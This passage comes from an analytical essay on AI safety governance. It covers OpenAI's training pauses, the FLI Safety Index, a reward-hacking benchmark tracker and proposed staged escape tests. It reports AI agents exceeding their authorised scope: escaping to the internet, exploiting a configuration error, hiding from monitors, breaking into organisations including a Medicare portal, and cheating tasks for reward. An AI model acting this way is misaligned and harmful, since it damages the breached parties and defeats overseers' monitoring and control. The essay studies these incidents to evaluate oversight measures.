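OpenAI set the period the outside investigators could examine and could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response to the incident, its plans for preventing another, or the events in May. The investigators were therefore in a good position to explain the agents' behaviour but couldn't examine why managers had missed the warnings.

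The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledged that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. An air-accident investigator with legal powers has less reason to worry about being invited back. Voluntary access still worked better than the terms suggest. The investigators' first visit was supposed to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they complained about gaps.

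### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of its work several times between July and October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In the table below, reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
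| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, for longer | The attack, and signs that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model that used a configuration error to reach the internet |
| Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

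OpenAI's Astra decision in August comes closest to an intolerable-risk threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model can count as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The framework required the company to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

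OpenAI thus acted on a limit it had set in advance, even though it wasn't yet sure the model had crossed it. This is some evidence that such limits can influence decisions even when a lot of money is at stake. But OpenAI chose this limit itself, and reaching it led to a slowdown and better security, whereas the threshold that experts rated in 2024 would have come from a third party and forced an immediate halt.

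Each of the two longer pauses in training followed an escape. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the first pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. About a month after that announcement, a model reached the internet again. The first repairs were not enough, though the September incident might have been worse without them.

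During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that take more effort.

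In the surveys, several experts doubted that a company would halt while its competitors carried on. OpenAI did so for two weeks and then for 11 days, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would stop for a year. It also decided for itself when to start again. The shelved model had a successor by November, when Zvi wrote about the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #195*. The company therefore lost one release and perhaps a month or two because of its internal tests.

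OpenAI also introduced a much smaller kind of pause in August. If its monitoring system raises the most serious type of alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This avoids the argument over how much overall risk is tolerable. However, the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

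### Grading companies on what they publish

The best-known independent scoring of AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation whose staff also worked on the 2024 survey. For the latest edition, published on 7 July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public data and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

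Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. Krishan (2026) notes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led in five of the six categories. But the graders criticised its military work, so a company can get the top overall grade despite conduct that some groups find unacceptable.

The index covers more than compliance, but it gives some evidence of whether companies keep their promises. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). As with Illinois's audits, a company can improve any score based on its own rules by loosening those rules.

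A low grade can also mean that a company published little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the questionnaire, and all four finished fifth or lower. They may be less careful than the leaders or less willing to answer questionnaires. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit companies that release open models.

When the index was published on 7 July, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May and had broken into the Medicare portal. The graders could not have known this, because OpenAI had not yet put the evidence together itself. Because the index relies on documents, it can show whether a company has a sensible safety policy, but not failures that the company has missed or kept quiet about.

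Testing the models directly avoids part of this problem. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker based on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model exploits loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two recent Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

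The result for Astra is good news because this kind of cheating led to the Hugging Face attack. But the benchmark has only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan also tested a released product, while the July attack mainly involved an internal model with reduced safeguards and a very long time to reason. The tracker's results also don't establish that governance produced the low rates, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have just put more effort into training their models not to cheat.

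### Lower-ranked measures that turned out to matter

Notifying a state authority before releasing a model ranked 46th of 50 measures in the 2023 survey. Three years later, a government that knew about GPT-5.6 before its release was able to restrict the preview while it tested the model. Specialists may have rated notification low because it does nothing by itself, but a government has to know about a model before it can test it.

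The eight priority measures in 2024 did not include restrictions on risky capabilities, such as browsing the web. Cutting off internet access became one of OpenAI's main precautions before it resumed training in October. The experts were probably thinking of restrictions on models that customers use, but in 2026 such restrictions were needed most inside the company.

Information security was also outside the top eight, and military-grade security came 25th in 2023. People usually justify information security as protection against theft, but in July OpenAI needed it to contain its own agents. After the attack, much of OpenAI's effort went into isolating research systems from one another and from the internet. Some of the same controls serve both purposes, so a funder who supports security work to prevent theft may also be reducing the risk of losing control of a model.

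One summer of incidents is not enough reason to reorder the whole list. The specialists answered in 2023 and 2024, when AI agents were far less capable, and nearly all the 2026 incidents were break-ins. An attempt to make a biological weapon would have tested other measures, such as customer screening.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has compared similar companies with and without one of these measures and counted the harm that followed. This would be hard because there are few frontier companies and most already do some version of testing and red teaming. Those that do more also differ in other ways, such as budget and model capability.

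Incident counts can even make the company with fewer incidents look worse. Suppose one company's agents break into 20 organisations and its monitoring catches 16 of the break-ins, while a second company's agents break into 40 and its monitoring catches four. The first company would report four times as many incidents although it had half as many. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, so its agents may have behaved better than OpenAI's, or it may have searched less thoroughly.

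Better evidence is possible for some measures. Outside testers could stage escape attempts in randomly chosen training runs at a company, without telling its security team, and publish what share the team caught and how long it took to catch them. Running this test before and after a change in monitoring would show whether the change helped. From 2028, Illinois's audit requirement may also allow a comparison between developers that must be audited and smaller ones that are exempt, but there will probably be too few companies in each group to learn much.

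For extreme risks, even these methods would measure only the steps before a disaster. No AI system has yet caused mass death or a lasting loss of human control, so there are no outcomes to compare. A staged test can show that a monitor catches nine escapes out of ten, but estimating how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe still requires a judgement about what the tenth escape would do.
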